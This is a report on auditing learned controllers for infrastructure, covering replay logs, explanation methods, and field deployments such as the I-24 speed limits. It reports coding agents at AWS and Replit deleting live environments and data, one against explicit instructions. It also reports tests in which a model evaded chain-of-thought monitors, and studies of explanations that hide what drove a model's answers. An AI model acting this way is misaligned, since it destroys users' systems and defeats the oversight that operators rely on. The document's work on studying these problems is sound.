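Suppose a stray sentence in a weather bulletin changes the setpoint a language model chooses, and a street floods. Investigators will want to know what the controller received, whether it would make the same decision again, why it made that decision, and what it would do in the next storm. These questions match the four senses of auditability (record, reproduction, explanation and prediction), and each sense needs its own test.

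### What a replay needs

A log of inputs and commands shows what happened. To reproduce a decision, investigators must also restore the controller that made it, which is much harder with some designs than with others.

| Design | What to store besides inputs and commands |
|---|---|
| Frozen network | Weights, input scaling, software and hardware versions, any internal memory, random seed if it samples |
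| RL policy that keeps learning | The same, with the weights after every update |
| MARL policies | The same for every agent, with the messages each one received and their order |
| Hosted language model | Full prompt and message history, model version, serving software, sampling settings, seed, complete answer |

Even for a frozen network, the weights file alone is not enough to reproduce a command. If the software divides the level by 10 before passing it to the network, and a later version divides it by 12, the same weights give a different command. Rounding can also change the command when two actions score almost equally, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, but from right to left it gets 0.6.

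A policy that keeps learning needs slightly more storage. A network with 10,000 weights takes about 40 kilobytes, so saving it every ten minutes for a year takes about 2 gigabytes. The saved copies let investigators reproduce any decision. To reproduce the learning itself, they would also need the training data, the optimiser's internal state and the random numbers it used.

When several controllers interact, the order of events matters. Suppose one battery controller sends another a message that it is about to discharge, and the message arrives at almost the same time as the second controller makes a decision. If their clocks differ by a second, the logs may not show whether the second controller had read the message before deciding. Each controller should therefore log the exact inputs to each decision as well as the messages it sends.

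Rosenthal lists six things to hold constant when replaying the language model in the distillation study: the weights, the template that formats the prompt, the sampling settings, the random seeds, the protocol for calling the model, and the company or machine that runs it. Even so, runs with the same seed did not match exactly at the temperature used for the main results. Rosenthal argues that at least three of the six are harder to hold constant with closed commercial models, because suppliers withdraw versions, update models without notice and hide their templates. An operator of such a model should store every answer in full, since it may be impossible to reproduce.

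The plant's record also needs enough detail. Rosenthal's software saved the column's state only every five minutes. In one case with a finer measurement, the true peak deviation was about 2.7 times the saved one.

### What a verified log proves

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests how much a log can establish, using two textbook tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot, a motor swings up a two-part arm. Liu trained eight agents on each task, each with a different random seed.

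Two mechanisms protect the log. The first is a hash chain, which gives each record a short fingerprint that also depends on the previous record's fingerprint, so altering one record breaks the chain from that point on. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, and the checker rejected the copy at that step. The second mechanism replays the recorded actions in the simulator and compares the results with the log. About 2.9 million steps matched exactly.

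Liu points out that these checks cannot show that the log was recorded truthfully. Someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute every later fingerprint, and the change would go undetected unless an outsider already held a copy of the latest fingerprint. A stuck gauge also produces an intact record of the wrong water level. The simulator check is unavailable on a real plant because nobody can repeat the storm, so investigators can only feed the logged inputs to the stored controller and compare its commands with those in the log.

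### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution methods are meant to explain a decision by scoring each input's contribution to it. Some measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Others replace an input with a reference value and measure the change in the output.

The two-neuron pump controller whose safety could be proved by hand shows how attributing a command to its inputs can go wrong. The controller pumps at 0.5 whenever the level is above 4.5 m. At 4.9 m, a small change in level doesn't change the command, so a method based on small changes attributes none of the command to the level, even though the level is the controller's only input. Another method compares the command with the one at a reference level that the engineer chooses. It attributes all of the 0.5 to the level if the reference is 4.0 m (empty), but none of it if the reference is 4.7 m, where the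 command is also 0.5.

Changing one sensor reading at a time can fail to show why a controller acted if it has backup sensors. For example, a controller might start the pumps when either of two gauges reads above 8 m. If both read 9 m, changing either reading alone won't stop the pumps, so each gauge appears irrelevant. Changing both together reveals the cause, but an engineer with 50 sensors would have 1,225 pairs to try.

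An attribution can also look convincing without depending much on what the network learned. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018), some popular attribution methods still produced nearly the same picture. An engineer can repeat this check on a plant controller in an afternoon, and a method that fails it should not go into a safety case.

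### Turning a network into a decision tree

Another approach replaces the network with something a person can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the level above 8 m?", that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduce a method called VIPER that extracts a tree from a trained network:

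1. Run the network in the simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the long-run reward expected from following the network, minus the reward expected after the worst available action.
4. Draw a training set from all the states collected so far, choosing those with high weights more often, and fit a tree to it.
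5. Run the new tree in the simulator, add the states it visits, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the best tree.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes take the plant to states that the network never reached. The weights make training focus on the states where a wrong action loses the most reward. Suppose that in a nearly empty storm tank the expected reward is 100 and falls to 98 after the worst action, while in a nearly full one it is 60 and falls to 10. The losses are 2 and 50, so the nearly full state gets 25 times the weight. On the video game Pong, the weights helped VIPER match the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points together), while an older method without them needed 7,967.

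| Task | Nodes in the tree | End points, each with an action or value | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A person can check a tree with 16 end points in a few minutes, but nobody will understand one with 4,879 by reading it. A computer can still analyse the larger tree, though that tree scored 4% less than the network it was extracted from.

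An extracted tree can score well on average and still have a serious failure that the original network lacks. In simplified Pong, the tree played 50 games without a mistake, but a verification tool then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top and proved that the repaired version never loses. They had no way of knowing whether the original network failed in other cases.

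Extracting a decision tree from a network works best if the operator installs the tree in the network's place, because the auditor then examines the controller that runs the plant. If the network still runs the plant and the tree only explains it, the auditor may report faults that the network doesn't have and miss ones that it does.

Extracted trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the original policy well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available compromise between size and performance, so a large tree does not prove that the policy was complicated. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that learn together. An auditor has to consider their trees jointly, for the same reason that separate proofs about two batteries could not show that they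 were safe on one feeder.

### Matching rules, different behaviour

Liu extracts simpler rules from the logs. For CartPole, Liu splits each of the four measurements into four ranges, which divides the possible states into 256 cells. An action becomes the rule for a cell, such as "in this cell, push left", if the agent took it there at least eight times and in at least 70% of cases. The cells are the same for all eight agents, so their rules can be compared.

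| Measure | Result on CartPole | What the result does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Every replayed step matched the log | Why the agent acted |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log decoded exactly | Anything about the policy |
| Rule coverage | Rules covered 98.3% of a combined policy's decisions | That the rules were right |
| Behavioural agreement | Two agents chose the same action in 51.4% of fresh states | That the agents share a policy |
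| Composition quality | The combined policy lasted 206 of 500 steps | That it chose well between rules |
| Value-model reliability | A policy based on estimated rewards lasted 9 steps | That such policies always fail |

The agreement result is the most important for auditors because it shows that agents with similar rules can behave very differently. The two agents shared 77 of about 133 distinct rules, an overlap of 0.58, and their rules never gave different actions for the same cell. Yet on 10,000 fresh states, they chose the same action only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. One agent kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, and the other for about 131. An auditor who compared only the rules might reasonably have concluded that the agents behave alike.

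Liu suggests that the cells may be too coarse, so that two agents share a rule for a cell but act differently in most of its states. The agents also visited different states. In the states that the weaker agent visited, the stronger one chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the weaker one split its choices almost evenly. Liu tested the behaviour of only this pair, so the 51.4% figure is weak evidence about other agents, but it is enough to show that rule overlap can't replace a test of behaviour.

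Liu also combined the rules of all eight agents into one policy. In each state, it applies the rule whose source agent followed it most consistently, and if no rule matches, it averages the outputs of the eight networks. On CartPole this policy lasted 206 steps, against 164 for the agent with the best training record. Four of the eight agents lasted all 500 steps on the same test, as did a policy that averaged the networks' outputs in every state. The combined policy performed worse than these, but it records which rule produced each decision and whether other agents' rules disagreed.

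On Acrobot, where fewer steps are better, none of the eight agents finished within 500 steps. The combined policy, which chose the most consistent rule when rules conflicted, averaged 443 steps, while choosing at random averaged 187. Liu traced this gap to a mistake in how the rules had been extracted. They came from training, when the agents deliberately varied their actions, but the trained agents always take their preferred action. After Liu rebuilt the rules from those preferred actions, choosing the most consistent rule took 142 steps and choosing at random took 234. An auditor should therefore extract rules from a controller running as it will in operation.

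Extracted rules can also interfere with the behaviour they are supposed to describe. When Liu used them to restrict the CartPole agents during training, five of the eight agents performed worse and three performed better. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions the rules had forced, and later evidence never overturned a rule.

### The reasons that language models give

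A language model can generate a plain-English explanation of its setpoint; the other designs here need extra tools to do this. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing something that affects the setpoint and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers to multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was the first option. Other prompts suggested a wrong answer. Such changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models' explanations systematically left out these influences and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers.

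Later models produce a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old and neither experiment involved a plant, so the method can be applied to a current controller but the percentages shouldn't be.

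Suppose a model lowers a tank's target level from 7 m to 5.8 m and gives the reason that heavy rain is due. An engineer can test this explanation by running the stored prompt 20 times with the rain forecast and 20 times without it. If the model chooses 5.8 m equally often both ways, the forecast did not drive the decision. The test requires a fixed model version. It covers only one reason in one situation, so the engineer would have to repeat it over a range of situations before trusting the model's explanations in general.

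A model's stated reasons can still help auditors find problems. In the distillation study, the model let its target follow the drifting product at one operating point, and Rosenthal found that its rationale described this behaviour. The drift stopped after the one-instruction change to the prompt, which supports the rationale's account. Someone reading the rationales during the run could have noticed the problem before the column collapsed. An alarming rationale is a good reason to investigate, but auditors shouldn't take a reassuring one as evidence of safety.

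### Reading the reasoning of 2026 models

The chain of thought may be more informative than a short rationale because the model uses it to work out the answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In a mid-2025 paper described by Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

*OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a test that OpenAI published in March 2026. The test gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and the models mostly failed to comply. This is reassuring because a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't reliably keep things out of it either.

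That reassurance weakened six months later. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical safety report, or system card, which describes the decrease in monitorability at most output lengths.

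The findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the monitors did not always detect the evasion. In other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, but concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

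A change in architecture may make this more urgent. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its computation without producing text. Forkast links this design to Astra's less readable reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until the reasoning becomes completely unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

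None of these tests put the model in charge of a plant, but they show that a newer model can be better behaved overall and still be harder to audit. An operator whose safety argument includes reading the chain of thought would have to retest that part for each new version. Counting suspicious passages would not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes clear that its measure of how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored covers only what the model writes down. The count could fall because the model no longer has such thoughts or because it no longer writes them.

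### The shield's log

If the controller's own reasons are unreliable, an auditor might do better to rely on the shield. The log of Rosenthal's shield records the rejected setpoints, their substitute, the violated constraint and the margins. At one operating point, for example, it records that the predicted purity of the top product exceeded its limit by 0.048 percentage points after six seconds.

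This fully explains why the shield blocked a proposal, because the shield follows only written rules. Rosenthal recalculated all 1,839 verdicts from the logged margins and found no mismatches. The log is therefore consistent, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because the margins come from the same simulation of the column that the shield used to decide. On a real plant, an auditor could test the margins by comparing each prediction with what the column did half an hour later. The log must also record which version of its rules the shield used, because Rosenthal added a small numerical tolerance partway through the work.

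A log like this can show that its owner's theory is wrong. During the experiment, Rosenthal predicted that blocks would follow disturbances that make the top product purer, but not ones that make it less pure. The log also recorded blocks after one disturbance that made the product less pure, because the actual cause was the specification, which was exactly at a limit.

The shield's log does not record why the model made a proposal. A blocked proposal looks the same in the log whether the model misread a sensor, misunderstood its instructions or followed an instruction hidden in a bulletin. An auditor needs the stored prompt and answer to tell these causes apart.

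It also doesn't show whether an allowed proposal was wise. The early steps of the column's drift passed every check, so an auditor who looked only at blocked proposals would have missed them. Logging the distance between each accepted target and the original specification would have revealed the drift from its first steps. For a system that could fail in this way, that measurement may be more useful than a page of the model's reasons.

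### Whether explanations help the people in charge

An accurate explanation may still not help an operator who has seconds to act. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air navigation service NATS, has used reinforcement learning to train an agent to keep simulated aircraft apart. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical supervised trial in which the agent recommends turns and altitude changes, and a human controller accepts, modifies or overrides them.

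The air traffic controller needs a quick reason for a recommendation, in the standard language of air traffic control. A developer investigating a strange recommendation needs the network's internal estimates, and a regulator needs evidence tied to competency standards. Auditors would need records of why the designers chose the reward, which traffic the training data covered, which version of the policy ran and how it performed in qualification tests. The network has only about 8,320 parameters, but its developers have not yet settled on a way to explain it.

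One option is to show the controller the agent's estimate of future reward, since a sudden drop might signal trouble. According to the case study, a low estimate does not mean the agent will fail, and someone would first have to compare the estimates with real outcomes. Other experiments support this caution. Liu's separately fitted estimates for CartPole barely changed from state to state, and those in the office-building experiment seldom identified the best command.

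More explanation can also make people worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were less able to spot and correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information to process. Trained operators might do better, but they also have to attend to alarms, radio calls and other screens. The same concern arises in the Bluebird case study.

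An operator study could show whether explanations help operators in a particular control room catch wrong recommendations. Engineers would plant wrong recommendations in a training simulator, show explanations to half of the operators, and count the errors each group caught and the good recommendations it rejected. If explanations raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, the study would need about 80 planted errors per group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A live trial in which one recommendation in 50 was wrong would need about 4,000 recommendations per group, and operators would miss some real errors.

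## Field deployments and incident records

A deployed controller can encounter events that were missing from its simulator, such as stuck meters or drivers who ignore signs. To judge a deployment, an assessor needs to know what the controller could change, what limited it, how long it ran, what it replaced, what happened and who reported the result. The fullest public account of these details is for a deployment on a motorway in Tennessee.

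### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The speed-limit policy that the MARVEL researchers had tested in simulation went into service near Nashville on 8 March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers, one for each overhead gantry along 17 miles of road. They all use the same network, as in the simulation, and each selects a new limit every 30 seconds, day and night. In six months they made about 35 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives 70 million decisions and 55 million trips for the first year.

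The controllers change what road signs display, but drivers may not comply. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane and highest in the slow lane, and that drivers heading into Nashville complied less than those heading out.

The signs had been working since June 2023 under a rule-based algorithm, which is the baseline for most comparisons. The developers test each new software version on live traffic data for about a month without letting it control the signs, then check it against a list of required behaviours. They had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

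### The mask and the guards

As in the simulator, an action mask keeps the speed limit from falling by more than 10 mph between consecutive gantries, following a US rule for slowing traffic. The controllers decide in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream. If that controller chooses 40 mph, the next one upstream can choose 30, 40 or 50. The lowest limit, 30, is always allowed, so every controller always has a permitted action.

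Three guards can then change the result:

| Guard | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | If the network picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, post the measured speed rounded up to the next 10, still respecting the 10 mph step | The network picks 30 while traffic moves at 47: post 50 |
| Maximum limit | Never exceed the limit for that stretch of road | The network picks 70 where the limit is 55: post 55 |
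| Debounce | If a sign shows more than both its neighbours, reduce it to the higher of the two | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

Finally, the traffic centre's own software checks the limits again and posts them. Staff at the centre monitor the road and can set a lower maximum, for example during roadworks.

The speed-matching guard reads the same roadside radar as the network, so it can't detect when the radar is stuck. A false reading of 25 mph rounds up to 30, the limit the network would probably choose anyway. The software fills in missing readings, but a stuck radar still sends readings. Zhang and colleagues describe no separate fallback controller for such a fault, so the defence depends on someone at the traffic centre noticing that something is wrong.

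The maximum-limit guard acts only after all the controllers have chosen, so it can widen the step between neighbouring speed limits. If the guard reduces one controller's choice from 60 to 55 mph, the controller before it on the road may already have chosen 70 based on the 60, which would leave a step of 15 mph. The traffic centre's final check might catch this, but the mask alone doesn't guarantee the size of the step that drivers see.

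An earlier paper by the same team, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a different debounce rule. Under this rule, the guard takes the lower neighbour, so 30, 60, 50 would become 30, 30, 50. An auditor trying to reproduce a decision would need to know which rule was running that day. The team has made this easier than most operators do by publishing the deployed algorithm and a recorded morning of traffic with the inputs and outputs of each step.

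### What "98% of the time" covers

The developers report that the learned policy is in charge up to 98% of the time. That figure applies to westbound gantries with a 70 mph maximum, averaged over day and night.

| Decisions that no guard changed | All gantries | Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all hours | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all hours | 87.4% | 97.6% |
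| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Over all 67 gantries, the guards changed about 84% of decisions, or some 5 million in six months. Most of these changes are harmless. The network was trained on a road with a single maximum speed, so it often selects 70 mph where the limit is 55 or 65, and the guard reduces it. The peak-hour figures are more informative. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven even on the 70 mph stretches, mostly to bring the sign closer to the actual speed of traffic.

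In these percentages, the mask is also part of the policy, so if the network's top choice was 70 and the mask allowed only 50, the decision still counts as the network's own. A decision that passes the guards meets the operating rules but may still be a poor choice of limit.

### The gap between simulator and road

The 2024 paper measured how much the real traffic differed from the simulated traffic, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one set must move to turn it into the other. If every simulated car travelled at 50 mph and every real one at 45, the distance would be 5 mph. The researchers drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulator runs and each of ten real rush hours, then compared every pair of sets.

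The simulator runs closely resembled one another. The real days varied more, but simulated traffic differed from real traffic more than the real days differed from each other. The simulated sensors updated every minute, while the real ones updated every 30 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch, citing the share of decisions that the guards left unchanged. But that share would also be high for a policy that followed the rules but warned drivers too late. The comparison with the earlier algorithm is better evidence because it checks what the signs showed against what the traffic did next.

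### Warnings before and after the switch

Part of the corridor has 276 cameras that track individual vehicles. The researchers used their data to calculate the conditions a driver would have met at each moment. A warning was due whenever the driver would drop below 30 mph before the next gantry, and it counted as a success if the gantry the driver had just passed was showing 30 mph. The test covered seven gantries on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs while the rule-based algorithm ran alongside without affecting them, so the test compared both on identical traffic.

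| Algorithm and its input | Warnings given when due | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned, camera data | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned policy missed fewer than half as many warnings as the old algorithm and raised no more false alarms. This is the strongest result from the deployment. The last row shows that better sensing would remove nearly half of the remaining misses without changing the network.

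The measured success rate depended heavily on the instrument. It was 98.0% when the researchers judged the learned policy by the same radar data that the policy used as input. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, which hides some of the slow traffic that drivers meet. An operator who evaluates a controller only with the controller's own sensors can easily miss problems that those sensors obscure.

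The learned policy also reacted faster than the rule-based algorithm to crashes and other unexpected congestion. Across 546 such events, which Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand, it responded in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes. The traffic centre's records, available for 337 of the events, lagged by more than nine minutes. Some staff now treat a sign that changes at an unusual time or place as a hint of a crash.

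### Did crashes fall?

The 2025 paper's abstract claims a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but that figure isn't in the paper's table. Crashes while the signs showed a reduced limit fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, and crashes at other times rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% may be the sum of the two percentages. Total crashes went from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

Looking only at the hours when the signs were active makes some sense, since a sign showing the normal limit can't warn anyone. However, the "after" year began in June 2023, and the learned policy controlled the signs for only 104 of its 366 days, so the result is mostly about the rule-based algorithm. The fall from about 221 crashes to 190 is also uncertain, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if crashes occur independently. The reported halving of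 secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier one, is too large to explain by chance, but it also combines results from both algorithms.

Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, written for the state's transport department, do separate the periods. They compare each one with the average for the same months in earlier years:

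| Period | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Cost of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of the signs | 448 → 369 | 198 → 164 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 | −30% |
| Rule-based support system, to February 2024 | 827 → 822 | 359 → 359 | 14 → 17 | 5 → 3 | −18% |
| Learned policy, March to December 2024 | 1,528 → 1,283 | 662 → 510 | 27 → 30 | 9 → 8 | +14% |

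Rear-end crashes fell by 23% under the learned policy, which is encouraging because early warnings should prevent such crashes. However, primary crashes had already fallen by 18% in the first three months of the signs, before the learned policy took over. Conventional systems can also produce gains of this size. A Belgian study cited in the 2024 paper found 20% fewer rear-end collisions after variable speed limits were introduced, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% lower rate of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia.

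Castro and Barbour attribute the $32 million rise in crash costs mainly to serious injuries. But three more serious-injury crashes at $1.25 million each add less than $4 million, and one fewer fatal crash saves $13.2 million. Something else must account for the rise, perhaps crashes with several victims.

Gu and Han used other motorways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes there would have been without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below that estimate. For serious-injury crashes, their table lists 29.32 predicted and 34 observed, which would be a 16% increase, but it reports an 18.1% reduction, which would require 24 observed crashes. They use that reduction to calculate that the I-24 project returns $1.13 for every dollar spent, but the return would be about 75 cents if there were 34 crashes.

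Castro and Barbour estimate a benefit of $4.98 per dollar spent. They assume a 15-year life instead of 10, use a lower discount rate, and include savings from fewer deaths, which Gu and Han leave out because the numbers are too small. They also count savings from reduced delays, whereas Gu and Han find that peak-hour delay per mile grew by 41% westbound, partly because traffic increased. Gu and Han's study doesn't separate the effects of the learned policy from those of the rule-based algorithm, so neither benefit figure measures the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

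The most recent official account, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), credits the system with a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor. But that figure covers only the hours with reduced limits, in a year when the learned policy ran for 104 days.

### Why 290,000 controller-hours are not 290,000 tests

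Running 67 controllers for six months gives about 290,000 controller-hours. That is close to the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to claim less than one failure per 100,000 hours, but the claim would not be justified even if there had been no failures.

All the controllers run the same network, so they share any weakness it has. A queue that grows backwards passes under one gantry after another, and neighbouring controllers use some of the same radars and respond to each other's decisions. Each controller makes a decision every 30 seconds from speeds averaged over 90 seconds, so consecutive decisions use overlapping data. For much of the night, the correct decision is the normal speed limit.

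If the corridor counts as one system, six months is about 4,400 hours. If no failures occurred in that time, it would support a claim of less than one failure in roughly 1,500 hours, or two months. This still assumes that the controller stayed the same, although the developers issued several releases. The sources disagree about whether it learns in service. Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation and then deployed, whereas Castro and Barbour write that the system is now learning from real-world data. If Castro and Barbour are right, the early hours are evidence about a version of the controller that is no longer in use.

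No one has defined what counts as a failure. A missed warning seems a reasonable definition, and the policy missed 11.4% of the warnings due in the camera test. A crash is a poor definition because most crashes have causes that no speed sign could remove.

The dataset contains 34.0 million decisions, about 4% fewer than the 35.5 million expected from one decision per gantry every 30 seconds over the six months. The missing records could be due to maintenance, lost logs or signs out of service. The cause matters for a safety claim because a controller is more likely to be offline when something has gone wrong.

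### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has given reinforcement learning more direct control over equipment. In early 2022, its learned controller operated valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The column reused waste heat, and experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage both product quality and liquid level. Yokogawa reported that the learned controller kept the product within specification, and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently in 2023.

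The 35-day trial shows that such a controller can run a real column, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. Running for 840 hours without a failure supports only a claim that the failure rate is below one per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. The trial also took place in January and February, so it did not test the controller in summer. The later, longer operation is therefore more valuable evidence than the trial reported in the news.

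In 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced that several learned agents were working at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out so the solution can be reused. The companies report that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%.

Savings like these can reduce a safety margin. An operator who circulates more amine than necessary has some in reserve when the incoming gas suddenly contains more hydrogen sulphide. An agent that reduces this excess may be achieving the same purity through better control, or it may be running closer to the limit. An outsider would need data on the purity of the treated gas over time, the number of alarms and how often operators took over to tell which. The companies seem to have published none of this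 data, nor the period and conditions to which the percentages apply.

### Data-centre cooling

The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres. Engineers began with supervised learning, training neural networks on past sensor data to predict how much energy the cooling plant would use under different settings. In 2016, DeepMind reported that acting on the resulting recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage, people carried out the changes.

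By 2018 the system was acting on its own. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within the safety limits. DeepMind described several external guardrails. The software discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain, the data centre's local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could switch back to the conventional rules at any time. Reported energy savings averaged about 30%. The system was closer to the design in which a learned model feeds an optimiser than to reinforcement learning, though people often call it that.

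Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later tested reinforcement learning at two real facilities outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the existing rule-based controllers. These savings are smaller than the earlier figures, but the baseline is much clearer. Jim Gao, who started the work at Google, has since co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned control for data centres and other industrial cooling. The public record lacks long-term data on how often the guardrails rejected an action or handed control back, and whether this became rarer.

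### Water treatment

RL Core, a Canadian company founded by reinforcement-learning researchers, wants to automate water treatment plants. The most easily checked related research is about prediction. In *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), Janjua, White and colleagues predicted sensor readings at a real drinking-water plant, where conditions change with the seasons and operating mode. Predictors that kept learning in service did better than those that stopped learning after training.

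Continued learning after deployment complicates safety evidence because the test record has to start again after each update. It is easier to accept in a predictor than in a controller, since a predictor can be wrong without moving a valve. There do not seem to be any public, independent figures on RL Core's controllers that include a baseline and a count of interventions.

### Language models with permission to act

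There is almost no public evidence on language models in live control of physical infrastructure. The results for distillation, office cooling and wheat came from simulators. No operator appears to have published a field trial that reports what the language model could control, for how long, against what baseline, and how often a guardrail stopped it. Using a model to summarise alarms for control-room operators does not count as live control, because the model is outside the control loop.

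There is more experience with software agents that can change live computer systems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a tool that customers in part of China use to examine their costs.

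Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also stressed that only one service was affected and said it had since introduced safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

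The two accounts are compatible. An agent chose a drastic action, and nothing outside the agent stopped it. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption, whether a person or an agent was acting. But that is also the argument for an external guardrail, and calling the event user error doesn't establish how often the agent would propose something similar.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. An instruction given in conversation is the weakest form of built-in safety. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that safety would depend less on the agent following instructions.

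Neither case involved pumps or breakers, so they are evidence about permissions more than about control. Deleting an environment is also often easier to reverse than flooding a street.

### What an empty record means

There seems to be no confirmed public report of a learned controller causing a blackout, a flood or a gas release. This may be because the controllers are safe, their guardrails catch their mistakes, too few are in use for a rare failure to have occurred, or failures have gone unreported.

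Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, but a learned controller that wastes steam for a week or trips a compressor at night will rarely make the news. If it does, the report may blame a valve because investigators didn't ask what set the valve's position. Reports can also make the opposite error and blame an agent that was in use during a failure but wasn't its main cause, as Amazon's reply to the Financial Times illustrates.

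Records can be incomplete even for events on a public road. Over about five months, Castro and Barbour compared the crashes that the cameras on Interstate 24 detected with two official databases. The traffic centre's database included 56% of the crashes, the database of police reports included 45%, and 36% were in neither.

Comparing the two databases with each other would not have revealed the size of the gap. Of every 100 crashes on camera, 64 were in at least one database, so 37 must have been in both. A standard method for estimating a total from two incomplete lists multiplies their lengths and divides by the overlap:

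56 × 45 / 37 ≈ 68

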